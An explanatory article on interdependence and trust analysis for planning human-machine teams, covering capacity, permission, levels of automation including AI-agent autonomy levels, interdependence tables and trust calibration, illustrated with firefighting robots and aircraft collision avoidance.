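# Interdependence and trust analysis for planning human-machine teams

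## Capability, autonomy and permission in human-machine teams

Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA) is a method for planning how people and machines share a job. A designer breaks the job into small tasks and works out who is able to do each one, who would be willing to, who has permission, and who could help. The result is a plan for a human-machine team, which is one or more people and one or more machines (robots, software agents, automated systems) working towards a shared goal. The method grew out of robotics research in Florida and at Delft University of Technology and took its present form in 2024.

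Firefighters at a burning building begin with a primary search, which *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) describes as a rapid first search to find and remove victims while the fire is still active. Suppose the fire service has a robot that can drive itself into the building, find its way through smoke and scan each room for people. The service lets the robot drive unaided but does not let it decide alone which rooms to search. An officer outside makes that choice, because the order of the rooms can determine who survives.

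This robot is hypothetical, but real machines are close to it. Rotterdam's fire department already sends robots to scout and extinguish fires where conditions are too dangerous for people, and Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, report that firefighters mostly steer such robots remotely. Hyundai Motor Group worked with South Korea's National Fire Agency on a firefighting robot built on a vehicle that can be driven remotely or autonomously. Gyeonggi province is one of two regions piloting it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Fire Department Deploys 'FIRO', Its First Unmanned Fire-Fighting Robot*.

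What the robot can do, what it may do and how much it does unaided are separate, and each can change without the others changing. The robot in the example has software that could pick the next room, but a service rule forbids it to use that software on its own. If the service relaxes the rule for empty warehouses, the robot will do more unaided with the same software. If heat ruins the thermal camera, the robot can do less, but its permissions stay the same. If a firefighter steers the robot by hand, it does almost nothing unaided, although its capabilities and permissions haven't changed.

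A fire service may have good reason to deny a machine permission to do something it would do well. Verhagen and colleagues point out that robots have no legal position, so people have to answer for what a robot does. Some decisions at a fire are moral, such as whether to keep firefighters out of a building when that means leaving victims inside. Verhagen and colleagues propose a design in which the robot passes morally sensitive decisions to a human operator and makes the rest itself.

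### Joint activity, capacity and dependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) supplied most of the method's vocabulary. It starts from the idea of joint activity, in which the parties' actions depend on each other over a sustained period. The idea comes from Herbert Clark's work in linguistics, as does the example of a musical duet. A pianist may play the same notes in a duet as in a solo, but also has to listen, keep time with the other player and show what is coming next. Similarly, a robot designed for joint activity needs the skills to coordinate with its partner as well as the skills to do its own task.

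Capacity is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do a task competently alone. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that fetches a soda. The robot has to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles, open the door and pick up the can. It has to know where the refrigerator is and what the right can looks like. It also needs enough battery for the trip. If the owner wants the drink within 30 seconds, a robot with all the right skills may still be too slow. Capacity therefore depends on the surroundings and the task as well as the robot, and a robot can lose it when the task changes.

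Dependence exists when a party lacks some of the capacity that a task requires in a given context. A blind person who wants to walk across town lacks sight, and a guide dog is one remedy. But the person then needs a way to control where the dog leads, a new dependence that exists only while the dog is guiding. Johnson and colleagues warn that such effects can cascade, with each remedy creating a new need.

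In the burning building, one sensible rule about who chooses the rooms leads to a series of engineering requirements. If an officer chooses, the officer needs to know the layout and where the fire has spread. The robot must then send back a map and pictures, which requires a radio link that works through concrete. Because links fail, someone must decide in advance what the robot does when it loses contact.

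Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage dependencies in joint activity. It covers both help the parties need and help they could benefit from but do not need.

Hard interdependence means that the task fails without the other party. In a train, for example, the cargo car cannot move without the engine, and the engine has nowhere to put the cargo without the car. They depend on each other only because they share the job of moving cargo, and without that job the engine would not need the car.

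Soft interdependence means that help is optional but improves the result. Telling someone to "watch your step" is an everyday example, since the walker would probably have reached the door anyway. Another is a message that a colleague is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest from their experience so far, without having measured it, that how teams handle soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones. A designer who lists only the gaps in a robot's capacity will miss useful optional help, such as a firefighter telling the robot that frightened children tend to hide under beds.

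An agent may also need help with something it has the capacity to do alone. Johnson and colleagues accept that the reason can be regulatory, such as an authority structure that permits or prohibits an action. The firefighting robot can choose a room itself, but the search cannot proceed without the officer's permission, so the interdependence is hard. A planner who analysed only capacity would list the robot as able to search unaided and leave the officer out of the plan.

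### Two senses of autonomy

In 2004, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished two senses in which a robot may be called autonomous. The descriptive sense concerns what the machine can do by itself, and the prescriptive sense concerns what it is permitted or obliged to do. In *Coactive Design*, a 2010 paper with the same main title as the later one, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues use the plainer terms self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

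The firefighting robot has considerable self-sufficiency but limited self-directedness. The reverse also occurs. A service might let a cheap tracked robot go anywhere in an empty building, but the robot would have to stop at the first flight of stairs. Obligations belong on the prescriptive side too. A rule requiring the robot to send every scan to a firefighter for checking forbids nothing, but it limits how far the robot can proceed without people.

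A single scale of autonomy hides the difference between what a machine can do and what it is permitted to do. One scale that Johnson and colleagues discuss puts full remote control at 0 per cent automation and a tour-guide robot at 100 per cent autonomy, and they object that any percentage in between is very subjective. A fire officer also could not tell from a score of 60 per cent whether the robot is unable to choose rooms or is not permitted to. Bradshaw proposed treating the two senses of autonomy as separate dimensions and measuring them for a particular task in a particular situation. ITA follows the same principle and works task by task.

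Permission is what rules set by people allow a team member to do, regardless of what it is able to do. It applies to humans as well as machines. For example, an officer can forbid a crew to enter a structurally unsafe building, even though they are physically able to walk in.

Withholding a permission from a machine creates work for a person, who then has to do that part of the work or approve it. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft (Centeio Jorge, 2026), includes the proposition that more human oversight of AI systems means more effort for the user. An officer may comfortably choose every room for one robot, but with four robots, the same rule could leave three waiting in a corridor.

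Johnson and colleagues argued in 2010 that better machines do not remove the need to plan how people and machines will work together. They used the history of drones as an example. Engineers first worked on self-sufficiency, such as stable flight and following a set of waypoints. As the aircraft became more capable, attention moved to what operators were willing to let them do alone. Plans for several drones working together then raised the problem of how the drones and their operators could work effectively as a team. A machine needs some autonomy to avoid being a burden to its team, but more autonomy does not by itself make it a teammate. For example, a person can help a robot navigate only if its navigation software accepts outside guidance, and engineers who set out to remove the person have no reason to build that in.

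### Trust and trustworthiness

A team member can have the capacity and permission for a task and still do it badly or avoid it. Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a team member likely to do a given task successfully in a given context. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, sort these qualities into competence and willingness, where willingness means whether the team member would choose to do the task in a given role. Trust is one party's belief in another's trustworthiness, and the belief can be wrong. Researchers call a machine's trust in a person artificial trust. Centeio Jorge imagines a small search robot that finds a victim under rubble and has to call for a human rescuer. The robot would compare its information about each rescuer's strength, speed and motivation to go to that spot.

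The designer wants people's trust in a machine to match its real record on the task in similar conditions, such as the same kind of smoke in a fire. Centeio Jorge notes that people who trust too much may comply too readily, which can lower performance or lead to accidents, and that high mutual trust helps a team only when it is appropriate. A fire crew that believes every "room clear" reading from a robot will eventually leave someone behind, but if the crew believes none of the readings and searches every room again, the robot saves no time.

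Centeio Jorge and colleagues class permission as an external factor, meaning a condition outside the team member that allows or prevents a task. In their introduction they count external factors as a third dimension of trustworthiness, but in their theory they treat external factors and trustworthiness separately. Separating them is better because, if permission were part of trustworthiness, a ban on the robot choosing rooms would look like a judgement of its quality, when the fire service may have imposed the ban only to keep a person responsible.

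### From Coactive Design to ITA

ITA is the latest stage of Coactive Design, an approach that researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed with colleagues at Delft and elsewhere. The 2010 paper set out the principle that an understanding of interdependence should guide the design of a machine's autonomous abilities. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, continued the argument, and the 2014 article turned it into a procedure. The 2014 article criticized existing models of teamwork for listing virtues such as clear roles and effective communication, which gave engineers very little to build from. It offered instead the interdependence analysis (IA) table, which lists the parts of a job and records who can perform each part and who can support it.

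Robot builders have continued to use Coactive Design. Team IHMC used it to design its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, according to the thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). The thesis also draws on the method for the interfaces through which experts program and supervise humanoid robots.

The 2014 IA table dealt with capacity. In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw added trust as another dimension for designers to consider. Centeio Jorge and colleagues criticized this addition because it covered trust in only the performer and treated trust as a single quantity that is hard to assess or update. Their 2024 ITA table replaces the single trust dimension with separate entries for ability, willingness and external factors, and includes an entry for human and machine doing the task jointly. Catholijn Jonker of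 Delft co-authored the 2010, 2014 and 2024 papers. Centeio Jorge's dissertation, defended in April 2026, has a chapter on the ITA framework, followed by a study of allocating tasks by willingness.

### The order of a designer's work

The 2014 method has three processes: identifying interdependence relationships, selecting and implementing some of them, and evaluating the change. The ITA paper describes four steps, from listing tasks to choosing who does them. Combining the two and treating permission as a separate decision gives a designer seven steps.

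1. Chart the work. Divide the job into atomic tasks, which need no further division for the analysis, and note who could perform or support each. "Search the building" becomes choosing a room, driving to it, scanning it and interpreting the scan.
2. Judge trust. Find out how well each possible performer does each task and whether they would choose to do it. The robot's scanner may be reliable in light smoke and poor in heavy smoke.
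3. Set permissions. Good test results for the robot's choice of rooms are a reason to consider granting that permission, but the decision still belongs to people.
4. Combine the findings in the ITA table. A performer who fails on ability, willingness or external factors drops out for that task.
5. Choose among the arrangements that remain. The table contains no recommendation, so the designer has to weigh matters such as workload and time.
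6. Build what the chosen arrangement needs. An officer who chooses rooms needs a live map, and the robot needs a way to receive the choice.
7. Test the team and go back where necessary. If officers in an exercise cannot keep up with the robot's requests for a next room, the designer might let it search one floor at a time on a single approval, which means reopening the decision on permissions.

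## Charting who can do each part of the work and who can help

ITA goes through a job task by task, recording who could do each part and who could help. A much better-known way to describe a human-machine team is to give the machine a level of automation, a single grade for how much it does without people. Designers will meet these levels in regulations, product descriptions and most research on automation.

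### The ten-level scale and its successors

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. Its ten levels are easiest to follow for a single decision, such as choosing the next room in the fire search. At level 1 the officer chooses without help. At level 2 the robot lists all the rooms it could search, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it proposes one. At level 5 it drives to the proposed room if the officer approves. At level 6 it goes unless the officer objects within a limited time. At level 7 it goes without waiting and reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if the officer asks, and at level 9 only if its software selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it ignores the officer.

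Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the scale as a reply to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The original paper was never meant to guide designers.

Later scales split up the machine's work. In 1999 Mica Endsley and David Kaber published another ten-level scale, based on whether the human or the computer monitors the situation, generates options, selects one and carries it out. A year later Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which could have its own level of automation. On their model the search robot could have a high level of automation for scanning rooms and a low one for choosing between them. The engineering standards body SAE International drew up a scale for cars, from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully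 automated), which the US road-safety regulator adopted.

### Objections to levels

In 2011 Johnson and colleagues pointed out that Sheridan and Verplank had meant their levels "for a single elemental decisive step". Other researchers had since applied them to whole systems, where a level means much less. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. For example, some of the vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars, could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous if its task is only to follow an empty road, though people might call it semi-autonomous.

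Higher levels also don't always give the machine more power. A robot that shortlists three rooms is at level 3, below one that proposes a single room. But if the officer has no other view of the building, the robot has already ruled out every other room. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever picks from them.

A level also leaves out much of what the builder needs to know. Level 6 requires the machine to inform the human in time to stop it, so the human must watch the machine work and have a way to stop it. The original table included no stop function. Johnson and colleagues took a version of level 6 and listed what each party would depend on the other for. To approve an action, for example, the human needs to know what the action is, why the computer chose it and how confident the computer is. These dependencies differ between systems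 at the same level.

### The debate of 2018

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a 2018 special issue on a position paper by Kaber, with replies from other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms of levels of automation and offered a more descriptive version of the scale used for cars. At level 3, for example, his version gives the driver more navigation tasks and more monitoring of the road and the system.

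In one of the replies, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to consider dropping levels altogether. They report that Kaber defended levels as handy and as the best tool researchers could currently offer designers. They answer that a model with poor predictions is not very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that has failed.

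A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that a machine's level predicts how well people perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that only four of the 18 had used participants other than students, and compared these four with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The correlation between level and routine performance was positive in one of the five studies, negative in another and zero in the other three. Five studies are few, and Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method behind the correlations. Still, a designer of a control room or a fire robot would be unwise to rely on predictions that come mostly from students doing laboratory tasks.

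They also describe two industries that tried levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. With experience they found no such hierarchy existed, because pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in different combinations. The airlines then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group had reviewed levels over five or six meetings. When its speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

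Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended levels of automation, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of the concerns about its use in design. In the model, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes matters worse when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning later reported little sign of it in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the effect, and criticized its measurements and low statistical power. The dispute leaves open how far the trade-off holds for professionals.

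Other contributors wanted to keep levels of automation but give them a smaller role. *From Here to Autonomy* sets out Endsley's model of how people oversee automation, which treats the level as one design choice among several. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes the replies and proposes using levels at the concept stage, to find feasible divisions of work between people and machines, and Coactive Design for detailed design and prototype testing. According to Kaber, Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, while a designer needs to know who can do what. An interdependence analysis (IA) table provides that information.

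Kaber's division of labour is sensible. A fire service deciding whether to buy a remotely steered robot or a self-driving one can compare them by level of automation, but once it has chosen, the level gives its engineers very little to build from. However, the evidence against levels does not show that interdependence analysis works better. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves warn against replacing levels with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust.

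Researchers also continue to combine the two approaches. *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level scale from NASA and pairs it with team design patterns, which are reusable templates for the roles in a human-machine team.

### Levels for AI agents

Levels of autonomy are now being used again, this time for AI agents, which are software systems that use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense doesn't depend on capability, so a highly capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action.

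The five levels are named after the user's role. In the example used to illustrate them, one agent has the same tools at every level and gets the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and leads the work. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
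- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue, for example because it needs a password or approval for a consequential action.
- **Observer (level 5).** The agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off in an emergency.

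The example strongly supports the view that autonomy is a design decision, because the agent's capabilities stay the same throughout. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels to classify the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

Other schemes define their levels differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy separately from its permission to take part in an action. At the lowest level, A0, an agent may only observe. At A1 it may propose actions, at A2 it may act once a human or an equivalent outside check has approved, and at A3 it may act alone within set limits. At A4 it may also delegate to other agents. An accounting agent could therefore have permission to take part in payments but only be allowed to propose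 them. One scheme in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) starts with a single automated task at level 1, covers a range of tasks at level 2 and ends with all tasks, without oversight, at level 5. That scale combines how much an agent can do with how closely people supervise it, which is the confusion that Feng and colleagues tried to remove.

Under their own proposal for measuring autonomy, an evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent doesn't reach a chosen score, the evaluator adds a little user involvement and tries again until it does. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. But, as with a percentage score for autonomy, an agent that can't work alone could get the same result as one whose developer made it wait for approval.

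A single level is also a poor fit for a job with varied parts. In the level 4 agent example, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval. To do this, the user has to go through the job action by action, which is also the first step in making an IA table.

### Building the table

Johnson and colleagues build the table from left to right. The left-hand columns contain a hierarchical task analysis, a standard technique that breaks a job into tasks and subtasks. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires. The remaining columns list possible performers and supporters, and the designer colours each cell to show what that team member can contribute.

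The method calls for dividing the job into tasks at an appropriate level of detail, and leaves the designer to judge what that is. It helps to separate sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, because a team member may be good at one and poor at another. "Check the room" combines at least sensing and interpreting: the robot may scan a room very well and still mistake a rolled-up carpet for a person. As a practical test, a row needs splitting if any team member would get different colours for different parts of it. If a further split would leave every colour the same, the task is atomic for the purposes of the analysis.

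For each subtask, the designer lists the capacities the performer needs, including what it must sense, recognize, decide and do. A subtask may need several entries. To scan a room, for example, a robot needs a view of the whole floor and a way to detect people through smoke. These are listed separately because someone may be able to supply one and not the other. A firefighter at the door could move a fallen wardrobe out of the robot's view but could not improve its thermal camera.

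Each arrangement, or team alternative, has one column for the performer and one for every other team member as a supporter. The designer repeats this set of columns with each member as the performer. A team of two therefore needs four columns, a team of three needs nine, and a team of ten needs a hundred, which makes the table unwieldy. To reduce the number, Johnson and colleagues allow a column to stand for a category or a role. A fire service with four search robots can use one "search robot" column for all of them if they have the same abilities.

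The supporter columns should include machines as well as people, because a robot can help a human perform a task, for instance by warning a firefighter about heat behind a door. Earlier work on robots mostly examined how a human could make up for a robot's weaknesses, but Johnson and colleagues treat the relationship as symmetrical.

The four cell colours mean different things for performers and supporters. The examples in the table come from Johnson and colleagues, except the last one in the supporter column.

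| Colour | In the performer column | In the supporter column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task. A robot finds its way around an office unaided. | Help may make the work more efficient. A robot works out the shortest route faster than a person. |
| Yellow | Can do the task, but not with perfect reliability. A robot sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug. | Help makes the result more reliable. A person confirms that the object is a mug. |
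| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough. A robot can lift 50 pounds and the load is heavier. | Help is required. A partner takes part of the weight. |
| Red | Has no capacity. A robot has no means of opening a door. | Cannot help. A person at a distance cannot steady a robot that slips. |

In the supporter columns, green means only that help would be convenient, and orange means that the task fails without the supporter. Red means that the performer has to manage alone, and is not a criticism of the supporter. Anyone who reads the colours as traffic lights will misread these columns.

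### Reading the colours in pairs

The colours become useful when the designer reads each performer's cell together with the supporters' cells beside it. A yellow performer is a sign that the arrangement is brittle and will work in a demonstration but sometimes fail in use. If a supporter is also yellow, that supporter can catch some of the failures, and the designer may want to build a way to do so. If all the supporters are red, none of them can help, so the designer has to make the performer more reliable or give the task to someone else. Johnson's team met a similar problem with a walking robot in a robotics competition. A half-second delay on the link meant the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put much of its effort into making the walking software reliable.

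An orange performer beside an orange supporter shows hard interdependence, so the link between them is part of the task and deserves as much care as the robot's motors. If the performer is orange and every supporter is red, the arrangement is impossible.

When the performer and supporter are both green, the performer would succeed without help, but the supporter could save it time. If the supporter is red instead, the performer can still do the work but has to do it alone. This may be fine for a robot that scans rooms reliably, but nobody will be able to notice if its camera starts to fail.

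When the performer's own cell is red, the designer should look at the alternatives in which someone else performs. If the performer's cell is red in all of them, the team can't do that part of the job, and the designer can learn this from the table before the team is sent to a fire.

The pairs cover only capacity and do not show how far to trust a performer whose cell is yellow. A robot that is wrong once in a thousand attempts gets the same colour as one that is wrong every third time.

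### A small example: Fong's robot

In a 2001 thesis, Terrence Fong described a robot that drove across rough ground with help from a person at a distance. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. Tall grass and a rock might both block its sensors, but only the rock would stop it. When it was unsure, it could ask the person, "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

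Johnson and colleagues use this robot for a small IA table in which the human helps to interpret obstacles. The version below adds a second alternative, in which the operator performs and the robot supports, and assumes that the robot's camera picture reaches the operator. The colours for the robot's abilities and the operator's help with interpretation follow Fong's case, and the others are plausible assumptions.

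| Task | Capacity required | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | A view of the ground ahead | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| Judge whether it is passable | Telling soft obstacles from solid ones | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive through or around it | Planning a path and steering | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

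Only the robot can sense the obstacle, because only the robot is there. In the middle row, yellow marks the robot's weakness as a performer and the operator's ability to help. This interdependence is soft because the robot can continue without the operator's answer. The operator is also yellow as a performer, because a ditch can look like a shadow in a flat picture, and the robot could help by measuring distances. In the last row, the robot steers well alone, although the operator might know a shorter way round. An operator steering over a slow link is less reliable, and the robot can help by braking before a collision.

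Without the middle row, the designer would have to give the robot a single colour for "avoid obstacles", presumably yellow, and the obvious remedy would be an operator who watches the whole drive. With the row, the operator only has to answer an occasional question. Johnson and colleagues credit Fong with looking inside the robot in this way. If he had treated it as a sealed box, he could not have let a person help with perception alone.

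### Tracing every route through the job

The colours describe each task separately and don't show how a team could complete the whole job. Johnson and his co-workers later added workflows to the IA table. A workflow is a diagram beside the rows with a point for each workable way to do each task. Lines join each point to the possibilities in the next row, so every path from top to bottom is a way for the team to complete the job.

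For Fong's robot, the top row has one point, the robot sensing alone. The middle row has four: the robot alone, the robot with the operator's help, the operator alone, and the operator with the robot's help. The bottom row has the same four. Multiplying 1 by 4 by 4 gives 16 routes through the three tasks. Some are hardly worth building, such as the one in which the operator makes the judgement without the robot's measurements and then steers without its brakes.

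The diagram is most useful for tracing what happens when something breaks. If the radio link fails, the operator can't help, and the only route left is the one in which the robot does all three tasks alone. That route depends on the robot's unreliable judgement of obstacles, so the designer might decide that without a link the robot should treat every doubtful obstacle as solid. If the camera and other sensors fail, no route is left, because all 16 begin with the robot sensing the ground. Spare sensors would therefore help this team more than better steering software.

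A long job has too many routes to examine one by one. Ten tasks with four possibilities each give more than a million routes. The designer can instead look for rows with a single point and for the routes that still work after a particular failure.

### How the table goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to make tasks too coarse, because a short table looks tidy. A row such as "search the building" hides the parts where a team member needs help and makes capable machines look worse than they are. Tasks can also be too fine. As the driverless cars showed, a machine seems fully autonomous when its task is small enough, and a table of small green cells can hide the work of combining the tasks. Johnson and colleagues note that most teamwork happens at the same time, but rows make tasks look sequential. An officer may have to watch one robot's scan while choosing a room for another, which could be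 impossible even if each row is green for that officer.

Assessments also become outdated, because a colour describes a team member with particular equipment in particular conditions. Johnson and colleagues stress that the table has to change along with the design. In the robotics competition, the remote operator could not see the hose that the robot had to pick up until the team had built an interface with video, so the operator's colours in the published table are correct only for the period after that. Smoke, a new camera or a software update can change a robot's colours, so every assessment needs a date and a note of the conditions.

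Dates matter even more for software agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, a rate of about tenfold a year. A design team that marks an agent orange for a programming task in January may find it yellow by summer, and a year-old analysis may be useless. The colour should not turn green just because a task falls within METR's measure, since a model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable.

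An assessment can also become outdated when tools or surroundings change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy and that a developer would have to renew whenever the agent's tools, model or environment changed. The same changes are good reasons to review an IA table.

The hardest mistake to spot is assuming that a human and a machine in the same row do the same task. Fong's robot judges an obstacle from sensor readings, while the operator uses a picture and lifelong familiarity with grass. They will tend to make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them but also to test them separately, since the designer can infer little about one from good results for the other.

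Handing a task from the operator to the robot also changes the operator's remaining work. An operator who no longer judges every obstacle has to notice when the robot needs help, which is a new task that requires its own capacities and should have its own row. Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing anything else.

The change can even invalidate the colours the designer relied on. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. Kaber sees a similar danger in cars, where drivers get less practice because they leave minor hazards to the machine, but still have to take over for severe ones. The danger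 is greatest if their skills decline faster than engineers can automate the remaining hazards.

An operator who was a dependable supporter when the designer filled in the table may be a poor one after a year of watching a robot that rarely needs help. The designer should colour the supporter's cell according to how well the operator is likely to help by then, and retest operators after they have worked with the machine for some time.

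## Judging how far each team member can be trusted with a task

A yellow cell in an IA table shows that a robot sometimes fails, but not how often. An officer needs the failure rate to decide whether firefighters can trust the robot and skip a room it has cleared. Trust also depends on things that capacity entries don't cover, such as whether an exhausted firefighter will go back for a second look.

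### Why one rating per team member is too few

Centeio Jorge uses the example of a punctual colleague to show that trust in someone for one task doesn't carry over to another. The colleague is a safe choice for a task in which only arriving on time matters, but being punctual is no evidence that they drive safely. An overall rating of a person or robot, such as "reliable", is therefore of little use to a designer.

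Trust also depends on the role, so a designer who asks only whether someone will do a task can miss important differences. A firefighter who can't carry a beam alone may be able to carry one end. Willingness can also change with the role. Centeio Jorge imagines someone who will carry a light object alone but not with a robot, yet welcomes the robot's help with a heavy one.

The situation also matters. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, argue that no published model of trust fits every context, and list features of the task and the team for choosing between models. One of these is how long the team will exist. People who have worked on the same production line for years have had time to learn who is honest and who looks after others. A rescue team that formed an hour ago has to rely on what researchers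 call swift trust, which is based on things like a colleague's role and training.

Judging how far to trust a team member is separate from deciding to rely on them. An officer who moderately trusts a robot's scan might act on it when the ceiling is about to fall, but insist on a human search when there is time for one. The officer trusts the robot equally in both cases. A designer should therefore record how trustworthy each team member is before considering who will get the task.

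### The Mayer model and its extension

The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published the most widely used model of trust between people at work in 1995. They defined trust as a readiness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. ITA uses the word "trust" for the belief that lies behind this readiness. In the Mayer model, the belief concerns three qualities of the other party:

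- **Ability** is the set of skills that makes someone effective in a particular field. A paramedic has it for treating burns but perhaps not for judging whether a floor will hold.
- **Benevolence** is goodwill towards the person who is trusting, beyond any selfish motive. A firefighter who checks a colleague's air supply without being asked shows it.
- **Integrity** means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, such as admitting that a room was never searched.

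How far people trust another party also depends on how readily they trust others in general and how risky they think the situation is. The outcome then changes their view of that party.

In 2021 Johnson and Bradshaw adapted this model for teams with machines. They added reward alongside risk. A fire service that keeps an unproven robot out of an empty warehouse might send it into a house where neighbours have reported a missing child, because there is much more to gain. They also included the available alternatives, since people sometimes rely on a party they hardly trust when nobody else is there. Other factors are preference, as when a pilot flies by hand just because they like it, and the context of the activity, including the opportunities and obstacles it presents. The adapted model still feeds outcomes back into later judgements.

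These additions mean that designers can't infer trust from use. A crew that sends its robot into every building may trust it a great deal, or may have too few people to do anything else. A designer who takes heavy use as proof of trust will miss the crew's doubts until a second crew arrives and the robot stays in the truck.

The trust column that Johnson and Bradshaw added to the IA table uses five colours, one more than the capacity columns. People can easily mean different things by the same colour, so it helps to define each one by a behaviour before anyone fills in the column. A fire service might ask its officers whether they would act on the robot's scan without checking it, check it occasionally, check it every time, use it only as a last resort or never use it. Officers can answer that question more consistently than they can rate their trust in the robot from one to five.

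### Comparing trust with ability

The trust column is most informative when read alongside the ability column. Johnson and Bradshaw illustrate this with a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Comparing the two columns gives four cases: justified trust, justified mistrust, unjustified trust and unjustified mistrust.

A real system of this type is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force and its partners developed over three decades. Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain that military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented or faint during a tight turn. Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's expected path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

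The situations in this table are invented, but they show how each case could arise with such a system.

| Situation | System's ability | Pilot's trust | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot faints in a dive towards a hill that is on the map | High | High | Justified trust |
| A new radio mast is missing from the map, and the pilot knows it | Low | Low | Justified mistrust |
| The same mast is missing, but the pilot assumes that the system will avoid it | Low | High | Unjustified trust |
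| The pilot expects needless pull-ups over mapped hills and switches the system off | High | Low | Unjustified mistrust |

Where trust is justified, the designer can rely on the system but still has to watch for changes. A software update or a move to a region with poorer maps could make the system less capable without reducing the pilots' trust in it.

Justified mistrust is a reason to improve the machine or divide the work differently. The designer can add the mast to the map, or leave obstacles of this kind to the pilot. Trying to build the pilots' confidence without improving the system would be a mistake, because success would turn their mistrust into unjustified trust.

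Unjustified trust is the most dangerous of the four, because the pilot sees no reason to take extra care. The quickest remedy is to tell pilots exactly where the system doesn't work, for instance by marking on the display the areas where obstacle data is incomplete. Training with staged failures can also help. If pilots still trust the system too much, the designer may have to prevent its use in those areas until the maps are better.

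Unjustified mistrust leads to disuse, which *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes as failing to use a system when it would be an advantage. Disuse of Auto-GCAS can be fatal, because if the pilot is unconscious and the system is off, the team has no way to save the aircraft. The designer should first find out what the mistrust is about. A pilot may accept that the system detects hills but expect it to interrupt a low pass that is under control. Splitting the row into "detect the danger" and "choose the moment to act" would show that only the second needs attention. Pilots might then come to trust the system after seeing how late it steps in, or after learning how to override it. Designers can bring trust into line with ability mainly through what people can see, predict and direct.

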